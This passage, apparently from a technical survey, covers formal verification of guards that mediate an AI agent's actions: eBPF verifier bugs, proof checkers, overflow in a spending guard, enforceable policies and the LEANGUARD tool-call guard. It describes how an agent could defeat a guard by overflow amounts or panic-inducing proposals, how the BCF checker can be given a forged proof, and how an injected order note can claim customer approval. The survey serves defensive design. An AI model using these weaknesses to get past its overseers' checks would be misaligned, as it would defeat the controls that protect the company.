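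VeRefine gave the same verdict as PREVAIL on 391 of the 401 programs that PREVAIL could handle and raised false alarms on the other 10. It took 0.06 seconds on average and 1.12 seconds at most. Hamza and colleagues treated PREVAIL's verdicts as correct, so the comparison would miss any error that both tools make. Shared errors are a real possibility because VeRefine reuses PREVAIL's parser and part of its range analysis.

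*BeePL* applies types to the source language instead. An eBPF program gets a null pointer when it looks up a key that is missing from a map, and C lets the programmer use that pointer without checking it. BeePL gives the result an option type, and the type checker rejects the program unless it handles the empty case first. BeePL also forbids pointer arithmetic.

Some errors depend on values that BeePL's types don't capture, so the compiler inserts run-time checks, including checks on array bounds, shift sizes and division by zero. The proof that the type system is sound is on paper, and no proof assistant has checked it for gaps. The paper's case study covers ten published vulnerabilities related to eBPF and matches each to the language feature that would have prevented it. Because these flaws were already known, the study is a weaker test than an attempt to find new ones.

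An inserted check also has to produce some result when it fails. BeePL's compiler rewrites the remainder `a % b` so that it gives 0 when `b` is 0. Suppose a guard checks that `amount % unit` equals 0 so that the agent can buy vouchers only in whole units. If the adapter cannot find the unit price and supplies 0, the remainder is 0 for every amount, so the test always succeeds and the guard stops enforcing the rule without crashing.

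### Rust and the Rex framework

Rust is a general-purpose language whose compiler rejects programs that might misuse memory, unless the programmer marks a block of code as unsafe. Rex forbids unsafe blocks in kernel extensions and does not use the kernel's verifier.

Rex proves memory accesses safe before the program runs if the compiler knows the memory's size. For memory whose size the compiler doesn't know, such as a network packet, the program gets a slice, which is a pointer stored with a length. Rust checks each index into the slice against that length at run time. If the index is too large, the program panics, meaning it stops instead of continuing with bad data.

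An ordinary program can end when it panics, but a panicking extension must not crash the kernel. Rex therefore keeps a list of the locks and other resources an extension holds. If the extension panics, Rex releases them, restores the kernel's stack and returns an error code. Rex also relies on its watchdog timer, and it measures stack use at run time if the program contains recursion or indirect calls. It proves less in advance than the eBPF verifier does, but it puts no limit on a program's size or complexity.

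These checks added little overhead in tests by Jia and colleagues. They rewrote BMC in Rex, using 326 lines instead of 513, and on eight processor cores it served 1.98 million requests a second, against 1.92 million for the eBPF version. Taking and releasing a lock took about 183 nanoseconds instead of 130, because Rex records the lock in case of a panic. The trusted computing base grows considerably, though. It includes the Rust compiler, which is larger than the eBPF verifier, and Rex's own library, which contains about 360 lines of unsafe Rust.

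When an extension panics, Rex removes it from the kernel, along with the maps it used and any other extensions that share those maps, so that the remaining extensions don't work with inconsistent data. If a guard were written in Rex, an agent that found a single proposal that made the guard panic would remove it for every later proposal. The system would then lose complete mediation unless it blocked all actions while no guard was installed. Jia and colleagues designed Rex to contain programmers' mistakes, not attacks.

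### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare relays web traffic for other companies' sites and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, a panic in memory-safe Rust code stopped most of this traffic for about three hours. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) is the company's account.

One Cloudflare product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers write rules that block requests based on the score. The model takes individual traits of a request, called features, as input. Cloudflare regenerates the file that lists these features every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network, so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

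At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind this file. The query that collected the features selected all the columns of a table without specifying the table's database. Until then, the query had access to only one database. After the change, it also had access to the underlying tables in a second one, so it returned many features more than once.

The program that read the file had reserved memory for 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. The new file had more than 200. (Prince also says that the file doubled in size, which doesn't quite fit, because doubling 60 features gives only about 120.) The program checked the number of features against the limit and found the error. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* infers that a function called `append_with_names` made this check.

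In Rust, a function that may fail returns a result that holds either a value or an error. The calling code must handle both cases, and a quick way is to call `unwrap`, which extracts the value or panics if there is an error. Cloudflare's code called `unwrap` on a result that held an error, so the program panicked and visitors to customers' sites saw an error page.

The diagnosis took a while because the outage came and went. Engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually, so the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part of the database and a good one otherwise. The team first suspected an attack. At 14:24 they stopped generating new files, then put an earlier, good file into the distribution queue, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing again.

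The bounds check kept the program from writing past the memory it had reserved, but the code had no fallback for when the check failed. It could have kept using the previous file, which the engineers eventually restored by hand to repair the service.

Cloudflare was also running an older version of the proxy, the program that relays traffic. This version didn't crash on the bad file, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. Avoiding the crash therefore didn't ensure correct decisions. The company's login service failed more safely, because people who couldn't log in got an error page and didn't reach the application behind it.

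Engineers can try to prove separately that code never panics. In this case they would have had to show that `unwrap` never receives an error, and so that the file never lists more than 200 features. Nothing in the proxy could establish that, because another program writes the file. The proof would have failed at the `unwrap` call, and someone would have had to handle the error or write down the limit as an assumption about the database. Jia and colleagues suggest adding proofs of this sort to Rex, with tools that let programmers write the proof alongside the code. Cloudflare plans to check the files it generates as strictly as it checks files from users.

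CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024 looks similar, but there the bounds check itself was missing. The company's security software, part of which runs inside the Windows kernel, receives frequent updates that define what it looks for. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) explains that one update led to an out-of-bounds read that crashed the kernel. According to the company's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a validator had checked the update expecting 21 input values, but the program that interpreted it received only 20. No test had covered an update that used the 21st value. This one did, and the interpreter read past the end of the array.

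Value-range analysis of the interpreter would have caught this, because the index could reach the 21st entry of a 20-entry array. The Hacker News (2024) reports that CrowdStrike added a run-time bounds check and now also verifies the number of fields at compile time. Rewriting the interpreter in Rust would have replaced the bad read with a panic, but a panic in the kernel can also crash the machine without something like Rex's recovery mechanism.

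### Wrong arithmetic in a memory-safe guard

The spending guard uses no table or pointers, so its memory safety is easy to prove, but it can still approve a payment of more than four billion.

Suppose `spent`, `amount` and `limit` are unsigned 32-bit numbers. Like the 8-bit counter in the rule scan, they wrap round to 0, but after 4,294,967,295. The agent has spent 60 and proposes to pay 4,294,967,236. The true sum is 4,294,967,296, or 2^32, so the machine computes 0. Since 0 is less than 100, the guard allows the payment. It then stores 0 as the new total, which restores the agent's whole budget.

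When the total is 60, this happens for 60 amounts, from 4,294,967,236 up to the largest number. A tester who tried a million random amounts would have only about a 1.4 per cent chance of hitting one of them.

The eBPF verifier does not reject the overflow, because the program never uses the sum as an address. By default, Rust panics on overflow in debug builds but wraps around silently in release builds. A Rust programmer can instead use an addition that returns an error on overflow, and the guard should respond to that error by blocking the payment. C defines unsigned addition to wrap around, so a tool that looks only for undefined behaviour will also miss the overflow.

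The simplest repair is to compare the amount with what is left of the budget.

```
guard(amount):
    if amount <= limit - spent:
        spent = spent + amount
        return ALLOW
    return BLOCK
```

With 60 spent, the right-hand side is 40, and the guard blocks the huge payment. But subtraction can also wrap round, so the repair works only if `spent` is never greater than `limit`. That condition is the invariant from the original policy, and the guard preserves it. If `spent` is at most `limit` before a payment and `amount` is at most `limit - spent`, then `spent + amount` is at most `limit`. The addition therefore cannot overflow, and the invariant still holds afterwards. Since the invariant also holds at the start, it holds after any number of payments.

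The argument assumes that the limit stays the same. Suppose the company lowers it to 50 when the agent has already spent 60. Then `limit - spent` wraps round to 4,294,967,286, and the guard allows almost any payment at the very moment when it should allow none. An extra test removes the dependence on history:

```
    if spent <= limit and amount <= limit - spent:
```

The guard now blocks every payment, even one of zero, until someone raises the limit again. The proof assumes only that no other program changes `spent` or `limit` while the guard is running, so it holds however `spent` reached its current value.

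Value-range analysis can automatically confirm that adding `amount` to `spent` does not wrap round. With a limit of 100, the first test ensures that `spent` is between 0 and 100, so `limit - spent` is also between 0 and 100, as is any amount that passes the second test. The sum is therefore at most 200, far too small to wrap round. However, the analysis cannot show that the total stays within the policy's maximum of 100, because it tracks the ranges of `spent` and `amount` separately and does not record that the amount that can pass shrinks as the agent spends more. Proving that the guard enforces its policy requires a method that keeps track of this relationship.

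## Does the proof cover the code that runs?

A processor runs machine code, but most proofs about guards concern another version of the program. Suppose an engineer writes the spending guard in C as an eBPF program. A compiler translates the C into bytecode, the Linux verifier checks the bytecode, and the kernel's just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates it into machine code. The machine code calls helper functions to look up and update the total in a map.

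Because the verifier checks bytecode, an error in the first compiler can't make the guard misuse memory, but it can change what the guard allows. If the compiler dropped the comparison with the limit, the verifier would still accept the bytecode. Errors in the verifier, the JIT compiler, the helpers or the processor can also undermine memory safety.

### Errors in the eBPF verifier

The Linux verifier is meant to be a sound checker, but it is a large C program with bugs of its own. In *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) searched the kernel's change history and found at least 22 security-related bugs in the verifier from 2021 and 2022. One let ordinary users do forbidden pointer arithmetic and so read and write any kernel memory, which is enough to raise the spending guard's limit.

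As of 2024, according to Gbadamosi and colleagues, nobody had formally examined the whole verifier. It has many features, and its code changes with every kernel release. Researchers have instead verified parts of it or tried to reduce how much depends on it.

### Agni: proving the range analysis correct

The verifier's range analysis has an operator for each arithmetic, logic and jump instruction, which works out the range of the result from the ranges of the inputs. Write γ(a) for the set of values that a range a stands for. An operator g soundly represents an instruction f if, for all ranges a and b,

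x ∈ γ(a) and y ∈ γ(b) imply f(x, y) ∈ γ(g(a, b)).

No real result may fall outside the predicted range. *Verifying the Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues, 2023) presents Agni, a tool that tests this condition. Agni translates the verifier's C code into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data can be satisfied. The solver searches for two ranges and two values that violate the condition. If none exist, the operator is sound for every input. The translation is automatic, so developers can repeat the check whenever the code changes.

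Every kernel version from 4.14 to 5.19 initially failed Agni's check. In the newer versions, the faulty operators gave wrong results only on inputs that another step of the verifier ruled out. When the researchers restricted the check to inputs that could arise, every version after 5.13 passed. The older versions had 27 previously unreported errors, which unrelated patches had since removed. For about 97% of the violations, Agni also produced a program of at most three instructions in which a register takes a value outside its predicted range.

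The result does not cover the verifier's other analyses, such as its tracking of which registers a program may read. The solver ran out of time on 64-bit multiplication, so the researchers checked multiplication only for 8-bit numbers. Agni's own trusted computing base consists of the LLVM compiler tools, the Z3 solver and the translation from C to logic.

In 2023 a full check took several hours to several weeks. In *Agni*, Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (2024) cut this to minutes in most cases by splitting the problem into modules. Rutgers University's *Verifying the eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel with Agni* lists Agni as part of the kernel's continuous integration, the automatic tests that developers run on code changes.

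Agni's proofs now extend to version 7.1-rc1, but they missed a class of errors described in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*. The soundness condition does not constrain a range that contains no values. Suppose a register must hold 15 and the program tests whether it is at most 10. The branch where the test succeeds can never run. However, the verifier keeps a register's known bits separately from its range, and older versions checked only the range, which might be 0 to 15. They followed the impossible branch with a range of 0 to 10, then used the known bits to raise the lower bound to 15, which produced an empty range from 15 to 10.

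The verifier recovered by treating the register as if it could hold any value. It still rejects unsafe programs this way, but it can also reject valid ones. In one outage, valid Cilium programs failed to load after a reboot, and a whole cluster of machines lost its network connections. The proposed repair drops a branch as soon as the range and the known bits have no value in common, and it adds 1.48% to the verifier's work on average.

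### BCF: letting an untrusted program supply the proof

The verifier also rejects some safe programs, because ranges can lose the relation between two values, as in the variable-length header example. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program with an 800-byte buffer. One call writes u bytes into it, and a second may write up to 800 − u bytes starting at byte u. The second write always ends by byte 800, but the verifier gives both its start and its length a range of 0 to 800. It therefore calculates that the write could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

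An SMT solver could prove the program safe, but solvers are too big and slow to put inside the kernel. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed a way round this called BCF, the eBPF Certificate Framework. When the verifier can't show that an access is safe, it builds the formula P ∧ ¬C, where P describes the path to the access and C is the safety condition. Leaving out some conversions between number formats, the formula for the example is

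0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and u + (800 − u) > 800.

If no u satisfies the formula, the access is safe. The verifier pauses and hands the formula to an ordinary program, which runs the solver and sends back a proof that there is no solution. The proof for the example has 33 steps. The important ones simplify u + (800 − u) to 800 and reach the contradiction 800 > 800. The kernel checks every step against a fixed set of rules, then resumes verification.

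The kernel doesn't need to trust the solver, which has more than 500,000 lines of code, because the checker, which has about 5,000, should reject a faulty proof. With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. Even the largest proofs, at about 8 megabytes, took under three seconds to check. Sun (2025) explains in *Re*, a reply on the kernel's mailing list, that the 512 programs remained after removing duplicates from 1,588 compiled files.

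BCF keeps the kernel's analysis and requires a proof only when that analysis fails, so a talk outline from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) calls it a hybrid. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, relies on proof throughout. The programmer annotates the C code, a verifier outside the kernel proves it, and a small checker confirms the proof for the bytecode. This is more work for the programmer, but the annotations can also state what the program should compute.

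### Keel: verifying the proof checker

Under BCF, an error in those 5,000 lines can let an unsafe program into the kernel. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte found 13 errors in the checker while working to formalise it. Some rules performed invalid algebra, and some code read or wrote memory out of bounds. For certain steps, which made up 7.2% of the steps in the proofs for BCF's own test programs, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the proof claimed. Sun had run memory-error detectors on the checker and found nothing, but these detectors only check how the code behaves on the inputs someone tries.

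One invalid rule removes the multiplication from y × a < x × a by replacing the comparison with three conditions: y and x differ, a is not zero, and y < x exactly when a > 0. The rule holds for whole numbers, but machine numbers wrap round. For example, if y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2 are signed 8-bit numbers, y × a wraps round to −128. This is less than x × a, which is 0, so the original comparison is true. The replacement is false because a is greater than 0 but y is not less than x.

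Anything follows from a contradiction, so one false equation is enough to "prove" any access safe. Cai and colleagues forged a 13-step proof that BCF's checker accepted for every formula, even ones that obviously have solutions. They had to apply BCF's patches to a kernel to test this, so the errors affect the proposal, not standard Linux.

Their replacement, Keel, has two versions of the checker in the proof assistant Lean. The first is a short mathematical program, with a proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution. The second is written in EmbC, a small fragment of C defined inside Lean, with a proof that it behaves like the first, never misuses memory and frees everything it allocates. This second proof holds for any outcome of the kernel functions the checker calls, including a refusal to allocate memory. A small program then prints the EmbC version as ordinary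 C for the kernel.

Keel also has to halt quickly on hostile input. It starts with a budget proportional to the size of the input and deducts from it before every loop whose length depends on that input. If the budget runs out, Keel rejects the proof. The budget is a ranking function, and writing it into the program is much easier than proving how a hash table behaves on data an attacker has chosen.

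A kernel with Keel gave the same verdict as one with BCF's checker on all 1,588 files and rejected the forgeries. It checked proofs 1.3 times as fast overall but used slightly more memory. The proof that the C code matches the mathematical version is 52,398 lines long, and the proof about time and memory is 12,863. The researchers developed both proofs with two AI tools, Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon, but they didn't have to trust the tools' reasoning because Lean checked every proof.

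Lean cannot check that the definitions match reality. Keel's trusted computing base still includes its definitions of machine arithmetic and EmbC and its description of the kernel's functions. It also includes the printer, the C compiler and the verifier that builds the formula. If an error gives the verifier too narrow a range, the verifier may approve an access without requiring a proof.

### AEE: enforcing the verifier's assumptions at run time

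*Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Sun and Su, 2025) presents AEE, a method that guards against wrong ranges. In the look-up of payment limits, the hard part is working out that `kind` lies between 0 and 15, since checking the look-up against that range is simple. AEE rewrites the program to check at run time that values lie within the predicted ranges, and to stop if one doesn't. If a bug led the verifier to predict 0 to 15 for a variable that can reach 200, the program would stop at the value 200, before the bad read.

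Sun and Su prove that this keeps memory accesses in bounds even when the predicted ranges are wrong. It also makes the trusted code 4.5 times smaller, though programs run 1.2% slower and take up 4.8% more space on average. The guarantee still depends on the final safety checks and the code that rewrites the program being correct. If AEE stops the guard, the system should block the payment, as it should after a missed deadline.

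### Unverified kernel code behind the helpers

Even a perfect verifier would accept some dangerous guards. In *HEIMDALL*, Dasu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a program that reserves 16 bytes for a file name next to its verdict. The programmer passes a helper the wrong size, which lets it write over both, so a long file name overwrites the verdict. In 5 of 60 decisions, this turned a refusal into permission. The verifier would still accept the program, because the helper writes only to memory that the program owns.

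Jia and colleagues object that helpers also run a lot of code that the verifier never checks. By their count, about half of the 249 helpers in Linux 5.18 can reach 30 or more other kernel functions, about a third can reach 500 or more, and the maximum is 4,845. Over two years, they found 22 bugs in the verifier and 18 in helpers. They also wrote a program that passed verification and then crashed the kernel. It passed a helper a structure containing a null pointer, and the verifier does not inspect arguments deeply enough to catch this. They conclude that developers bear the burden of verification without getting the safety it is meant to provide, and that kernel extensions should rely on a safe language and run-time checks instead.

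The objection is right about what the verifier's proof covers, but how much it matters depends on the guard. The counts include every function a helper might reach, and a guard uses only a few helpers. The spending guard needs two, one to look up a map entry and one to update it. The older BPF filters that seccomp uses can't call helpers at all. An engineer can reduce this part of the trusted computing base by designing the guard to rely less on kernel helpers.

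Several projects have since narrowed the gap. Rex, which Jia and colleagues built on their earlier argument, puts a typed Rust interface in front of the kernel's functions, so the compiler can reject some of the bad inputs that the verifier misses. Keel's proof holds for any result its seven kernel operations may return, provided they meet their stated contracts. Neither project proves the kernel code correct. The seL4 proof does cover a kernel, but seL4 has only a tiny fraction of Linux's code.

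### Three ways to check a compiler

Compiler errors can change a guard's decisions without changing its source code. Linux's JIT compiler for the older version of BPF once replaced division by a constant k with a faster multiplication. It computed (2^32 + k − 1) / k in advance, multiplied the dividend by the result and discarded the lowest 32 bits. When k is 1, the formula gives 2^32, which wraps round to 0 in a 32-bit variable, so anything divided by 1 gave 0. A guard that divided an amount by a unit price of 1 before comparing it with the limit would have allowed every payment. In *Jitk*, Wang, Lazar and colleagues collected this and similar errors from several operating systems.

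One remedy is to verify the compiler. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and others developed with the proof assistant Coq, comes with a proof that the machine code for every program it compiles does only what the source program allows. The proof holds only if the source has no undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array, so an engineer has to prove memory safety first. VeriPhy, a toolchain for guards on moving machines, also relies on a verified compiler.

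Jitk extends CompCert to seccomp filters. Wang and colleagues prove that the machine code does what the filter's bytecode specifies, and that it never divides by zero or reads out of bounds. They also provide a small language for rules such as "allow this system call" or "make that one fail", and the proof covers the translation from those rules to machine code. OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login, ran on Jitk without changes. Gbadamosi and colleagues mention separate work that applied automated proof to eBPF's JIT compilers.

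A verified compiler takes years to build, and the alternative is to leave the compiler unverified and prove each of its translations correct. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) does this for Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. A Copilot program describes endless streams of values, and the compiler turns it into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory.

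Their example is a thermostat that switches the heating according to the average of five temperatures. The C program keeps the five in an array, with an index that marks the oldest. The tool shows that the two versions agree by using a bisimulation, a relation between the states of two programs that holds at the start and that every pair of matching steps preserves. The relation here is that after n steps, the five array entries, read from the index onwards and wrapping round at the end, equal elements n to n + 4 of the stream. The next step overwrites the oldest entry with element n + 5 and moves the index forward by one. Reading from the new index gives elements n + 1 to n + 5, so the relation still holds. Both versions therefore average the same numbers and switch the heating at the same moments.

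The tool, CopilotVerifier, generates these conditions and passes them to an SMT solver. It found several errors in the Copilot compiler. In one, the C code gave the sign of 0 as 1, but Copilot defines it as 0. The project took just under a year. CopilotVerifier checks the C program after translation into LLVM's intermediate code, so the proof still assumes that the compiler producing the final machine code is correct.

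Each translation can be proved correct even when verifying the translator itself is infeasible. Dasu and colleagues have a language model rewrite eBPF programs from C into Rust, then compare the bytecode of the two versions, including every change the programs make to a map. They proved 96 of 102 translations equivalent. For the other six, the analysis ran out of time or memory on at least part of the program. The proofs exclude runs that trigger known safety errors in the C version, since a good translation should behave differently there.

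Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing access-control policies, uses differential testing to check its production code against a formal model. Engineers write the model of the policy evaluator in Lean and prove theorems about it, for example that a policy forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. The production evaluator is a separate program in Rust, which the proofs do not cover. Automated tests run both programs on large numbers of generated policies and requests and report any disagreement.

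This is weaker than proof, because the theorems are about the model, and testing links the model to the production code only for the inputs tested. In the spending guard, a Lean model with unlimited whole numbers would correctly block the huge payments, while code with 32-bit numbers would overflow and allow them. Random tests would rarely hit an amount that reveals the difference. A million random tests without a disagreement show only, with 95% confidence, that the model and the code disagree on fewer than about three inputs in a million, and an agent searching for a weakness doesn't pick amounts at random. Testers can improve their chances by concentrating on very large numbers and other boundary cases, but only if they think of the right ones.

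Differential testing runs the compiled program, so it can also expose compiler and library errors that a proof about source code can miss. A proof about a model with no such tests can leave a wider gap between what is proved and the code that runs. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* reports a Lean proof about part of a Linux driver, but the theorem concerns a re-modelled version of the code. Assertions check that this version lays out its data as the kernel does.

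### What each guard has to trust

An engineer can compile a guard written in Lean with Lean's own compiler, which translates it into C and links it with a runtime library that manages memory and large numbers. Neither the compiler nor the library has a correctness proof. Lean also lets a programmer attach a faster C version to a function, but theorems about the function still refer to the original definition. Keel's method avoids the runtime library but adds the printer and the definition of EmbC to the trusted computing base.

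All these proofs assume that the hardware works as described. If one bit flips in the memory that holds the spending limit, 100 can become 1,048,676, and a correctly compiled guard will enforce the new limit. Error-correcting memory makes this less likely.

The table compares the trusted computing bases of an eBPF guard, a Copilot monitor checked with CopilotVerifier, and a guard compiled with Lean's compiler.

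| | eBPF guard | Copilot monitor | Guard written in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | Memory safety and termination of the bytecode | Agreement between the C code and the Copilot program, including when either can crash | The properties that the engineer stated and proved about the Lean program |
| Trusted checker | Linux verifier (Agni covers its range analysis) | CopilotVerifier, its SMT solver and its models of Copilot and LLVM | Lean's proof-checking kernel and standard axioms |
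| Trusted compiler | JIT compiler; for policy compliance, also the compiler from C to bytecode | C compiler | Lean's compiler and a C compiler |
| Trusted runtime and libraries | Helpers and maps | Code that supplies the inputs and responds to the monitor's triggers | Lean's runtime library and any C code attached to functions |
| Trusted operating system | The rest of the Linux kernel | The vehicle's operating system, if it has one | The operating system that runs the guard |
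| Trusted hardware | Processor and memory | Processor, memory and sensors | Processor and memory |

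## Can a guard be proved to enforce its policy?

Termination and memory safety mean the same thing for every guard, but each guard has its own policy. Some policies cannot be enforced by any guard, even one without errors.

### What a guard can enforce by stopping a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studies monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it if its next step would break the policy. He proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. More precisely, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. The spending limit is a safety property because once the total exceeds 100, nothing the agent does next can undo the violation.

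The proof depends on what a monitor can observe. It observes only one run, so the rule must be one that each run satisfies or breaks on its own. This excludes the rule that an agent's emails must reveal nothing about a secret, because whether they do depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different. A monitor also can't observe future steps, so it has to stop a run as soon as the run breaks the rule. Later steps might have corrected the violation, but the program could end before taking them.

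Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has to remember only whether the program has read a file. It also has to recognise every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be hard to find. Basin (2012) notes that history-based access control, in which permission depends on earlier actions, also consists of safety properties.

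A rule that every approved invoice is eventually paid is not a safety property. However long an invoice has waited, the agent could still pay it later, so the rule is never definitely broken. A guard that can only stop the agent can't enforce this rule, because it can't make the agent pay.

Even some safety properties are unenforceable. Suppose a rule forbids making any customer wait more than ten seconds. A monitor can detect a breach, but it cannot prevent one by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit.

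Schneider also shows that two such monitors used together enforce both of their rules. A company can therefore add a guard that checks payees without proving the spending guard again. This doesn't follow if the guards can replace actions, because one guard's replacement might break the other's rule.

### Holding actions back

Schneider considered it a minor change to let a monitor replace a forbidden step with an acceptable one. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker show that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can suppress a series of actions and insert them again later.

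Suppose every payment must have an entry in the company's accounts. A run that consists of a payment alone breaks this rule, but a later entry corrects the violation, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor can still enforce it by holding back the payment while the agent continues as if it had gone through, then releasing both the payment and the entry once the agent has written the entry. If the agent never writes the entry, the monitor never releases the payment.

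Ligatti and colleagues call the rules that a monitor can enforce in this way renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are rules that let a transaction be incomplete for a while but require it to be complete at the end.

The method works only for actions whose effects the monitor can imitate. If the agent needs a reply to an email or a supplier's confirmation of an order before it can continue, the monitor has to let the email or order through. A guard that must allow or block each proposal at once can't use the method at all.

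### Shields

A shield is a guard that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed shields for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In reinforcement learning, a component learns by trial and error and may try dangerous actions.

One example is a controller for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Whether it is open or closed, 0 to 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must hold each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore has to act before the tank is full. It refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because a valve opened at 94 would have to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and none out.

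An algorithm finds this threshold by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. It needs the safety rule and a rough model of what the environment can do. The algorithm starts with the set of all states that satisfy the rule. It then removes any state in which some move by the environment would leave the controller without an action that is sure to stay in the set. Removing a state may mean that others must be removed too, so the algorithm repeats this step until the set stops changing. From any remaining state, the controller can stay safe forever. The game for the water tank has 602 states.

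Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way enforces the rule and always leaves the controller at least one action. They also prove minimum interference, meaning that the shield forbids an action only if a violation could follow in some environment that fits the model. These results depend on the model, so the guarantee no longer holds if water can flow in at 3 litres a second.

A shield can either give the learned component a list of safe actions or correct its choice afterwards. Correction also works for a component that has finished training, and the component needs no information about the shield. *Follow the STARs* (2025) extends shielding to ω-regular rules, a larger class that can also require something to keep happening, such as a robot repeatedly returning to its charger.

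The spending guard doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can always block a payment and leave the total unchanged. It would need to if the company also had to pay a subscription of 30 from the same budget at the end of the month. With 60 spent, a payment of 20 is within the limit, but the subscription would then bring the total to 110. A guard that planned ahead would refuse any payment above 10 until the company had paid the subscription.

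### Proving that the spending guard keeps to its limit

The earlier argument that the repaired spending guard never lets the total exceed its limit was an informal proof by induction. Let L be the limit and sₖ the total after k requests. The claim is that sₖ ≤ L for every k.

It holds at the start, because s₀ is 60 and L is 100. If it holds after k requests and the guard allows an amount a, then a ≤ L − sₖ, so

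sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + a ≤ sₖ + (L − sₖ) = L.

A blocked payment leaves the total unchanged, so the claim holds after any number of requests.

In the proof assistant Lean, the step from one request to the next looks like this:

```
def newTotal (limit spent amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  if spent + amount ≤ limit then spent + amount else spent

theorem stays_within_limit (limit spent amount : Nat)
    (h : spent ≤ limit) : newTotal limit spent amount ≤ limit := by
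  unfold newTotal
  split
  · assumption
  · exact h
```

The definition gives the total after one request. The theorem is that if the total was within the limit before the request, it still is afterwards. The last four lines prove this separately for allowed and blocked payments. `Nat` stands for whole numbers of any size, so this version does not account for overflow.

A policy is often too weak to serve as its own induction hypothesis. Suppose a guard must keep total spending within 100. It stores the amount `left`, initially 100, allows a payment if it is at most `left`, and then subtracts it. A state with 90 spent and 50 left satisfies the policy, but the guard would then allow a payment of 50, bringing the total to 140. No real run reaches that state, but the induction step must cover every state that satisfies the hypothesis, so the proof fails. We can fix this by proving the stronger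 invariant that the amount spent and the amount left add up to 100. Each allowed payment increases the amount spent and reduces `left` equally, so the sum stays the same, and the policy follows because `left` is never negative. Finding the stronger invariant is often the hardest part of such a proof.

The induction also assumes that the guard handles one request at a time. The proof treats each request as a single step from sₖ to sₖ₊₁, but the guard reads the total, tests it and then writes a new one. If a second request can read the old total before the first writes the new one, the proof no longer applies.

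### Rules about history in LEANGUARD

A real company policy may contain dozens of rules, many of which depend on earlier events. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard written in Lean for such policies. The guard checks a language-model agent's tool calls, which are structured requests for actions such as changing an order or issuing a refund.

LEANGUARD intercepts each call before it reaches the tool. An adapter collects the facts used by the rules from the company's own database and a record of earlier events. Text that a tool returns never counts as evidence. If an attacker adds a note to an order saying "the customer has already approved this", the agent may treat it as true, but the guard still finds no approval on record. LEANGUARD also ties each approval to one version of the data and reserves single-use actions before they run.

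A policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. In a policy for the payment agent, a permit might cover payments to suppliers. Requirements might be that the payment fits the budget and that a manager has confirmed it. A forbid might rule out any payment to a blocked account. If p, r and f stand for the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to a call, LEANGUARD decides by the formula

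allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ …) ∧ no errors.

The guard allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, and no forbid holds. It therefore denies calls by default, and a broad permit cannot override a forbid or an unmet requirement.

Under the "no errors" condition, LEANGUARD treats missing or malformed data as an error, not as a false answer, and denies the call. Without this rule, if the list of blocked accounts failed to load, an evaluator might treat the payee as not on the list and allow the payment.

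Rules can refer to the past with three operators:

- ONCE requires that a matching event happened earlier, for instance that the agent has looked up an order before changing it.
- PREVIOUS requires that the latest relevant event had some property.
- SINCE requires that a condition has held continuously since some event, for instance that a customer has stayed logged in since confirming a purchase.

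A rule can limit each operator to a time period, such as the last ten minutes, or to events that concern the same customer or order. Because these operators don't depend on future events, the guard can decide every rule when the agent proposes the call. The policies are therefore safety properties in Schneider's sense.

### The admission theorem

The evaluator that applies these rules could itself have bugs, such as measuring a ten-minute window from the wrong event. Sankar and colleagues therefore define the meaning of the policy language a second time, in LeanLTL, a Lean library for linear temporal logic. This logic describes sequences of events with operators such as "next", "finally" and "until".

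LEANGUARD's rules describe past events, but temporal logic normally describes future ones, so the definition uses a sequence of histories that runs backward in time. If event e₁ happened before e₂, the sequence begins with the history [e₂, e₁], continues with [e₁] and ends with the empty history. ONCE then becomes "finally", SINCE becomes "until" and PREVIOUS becomes "next".

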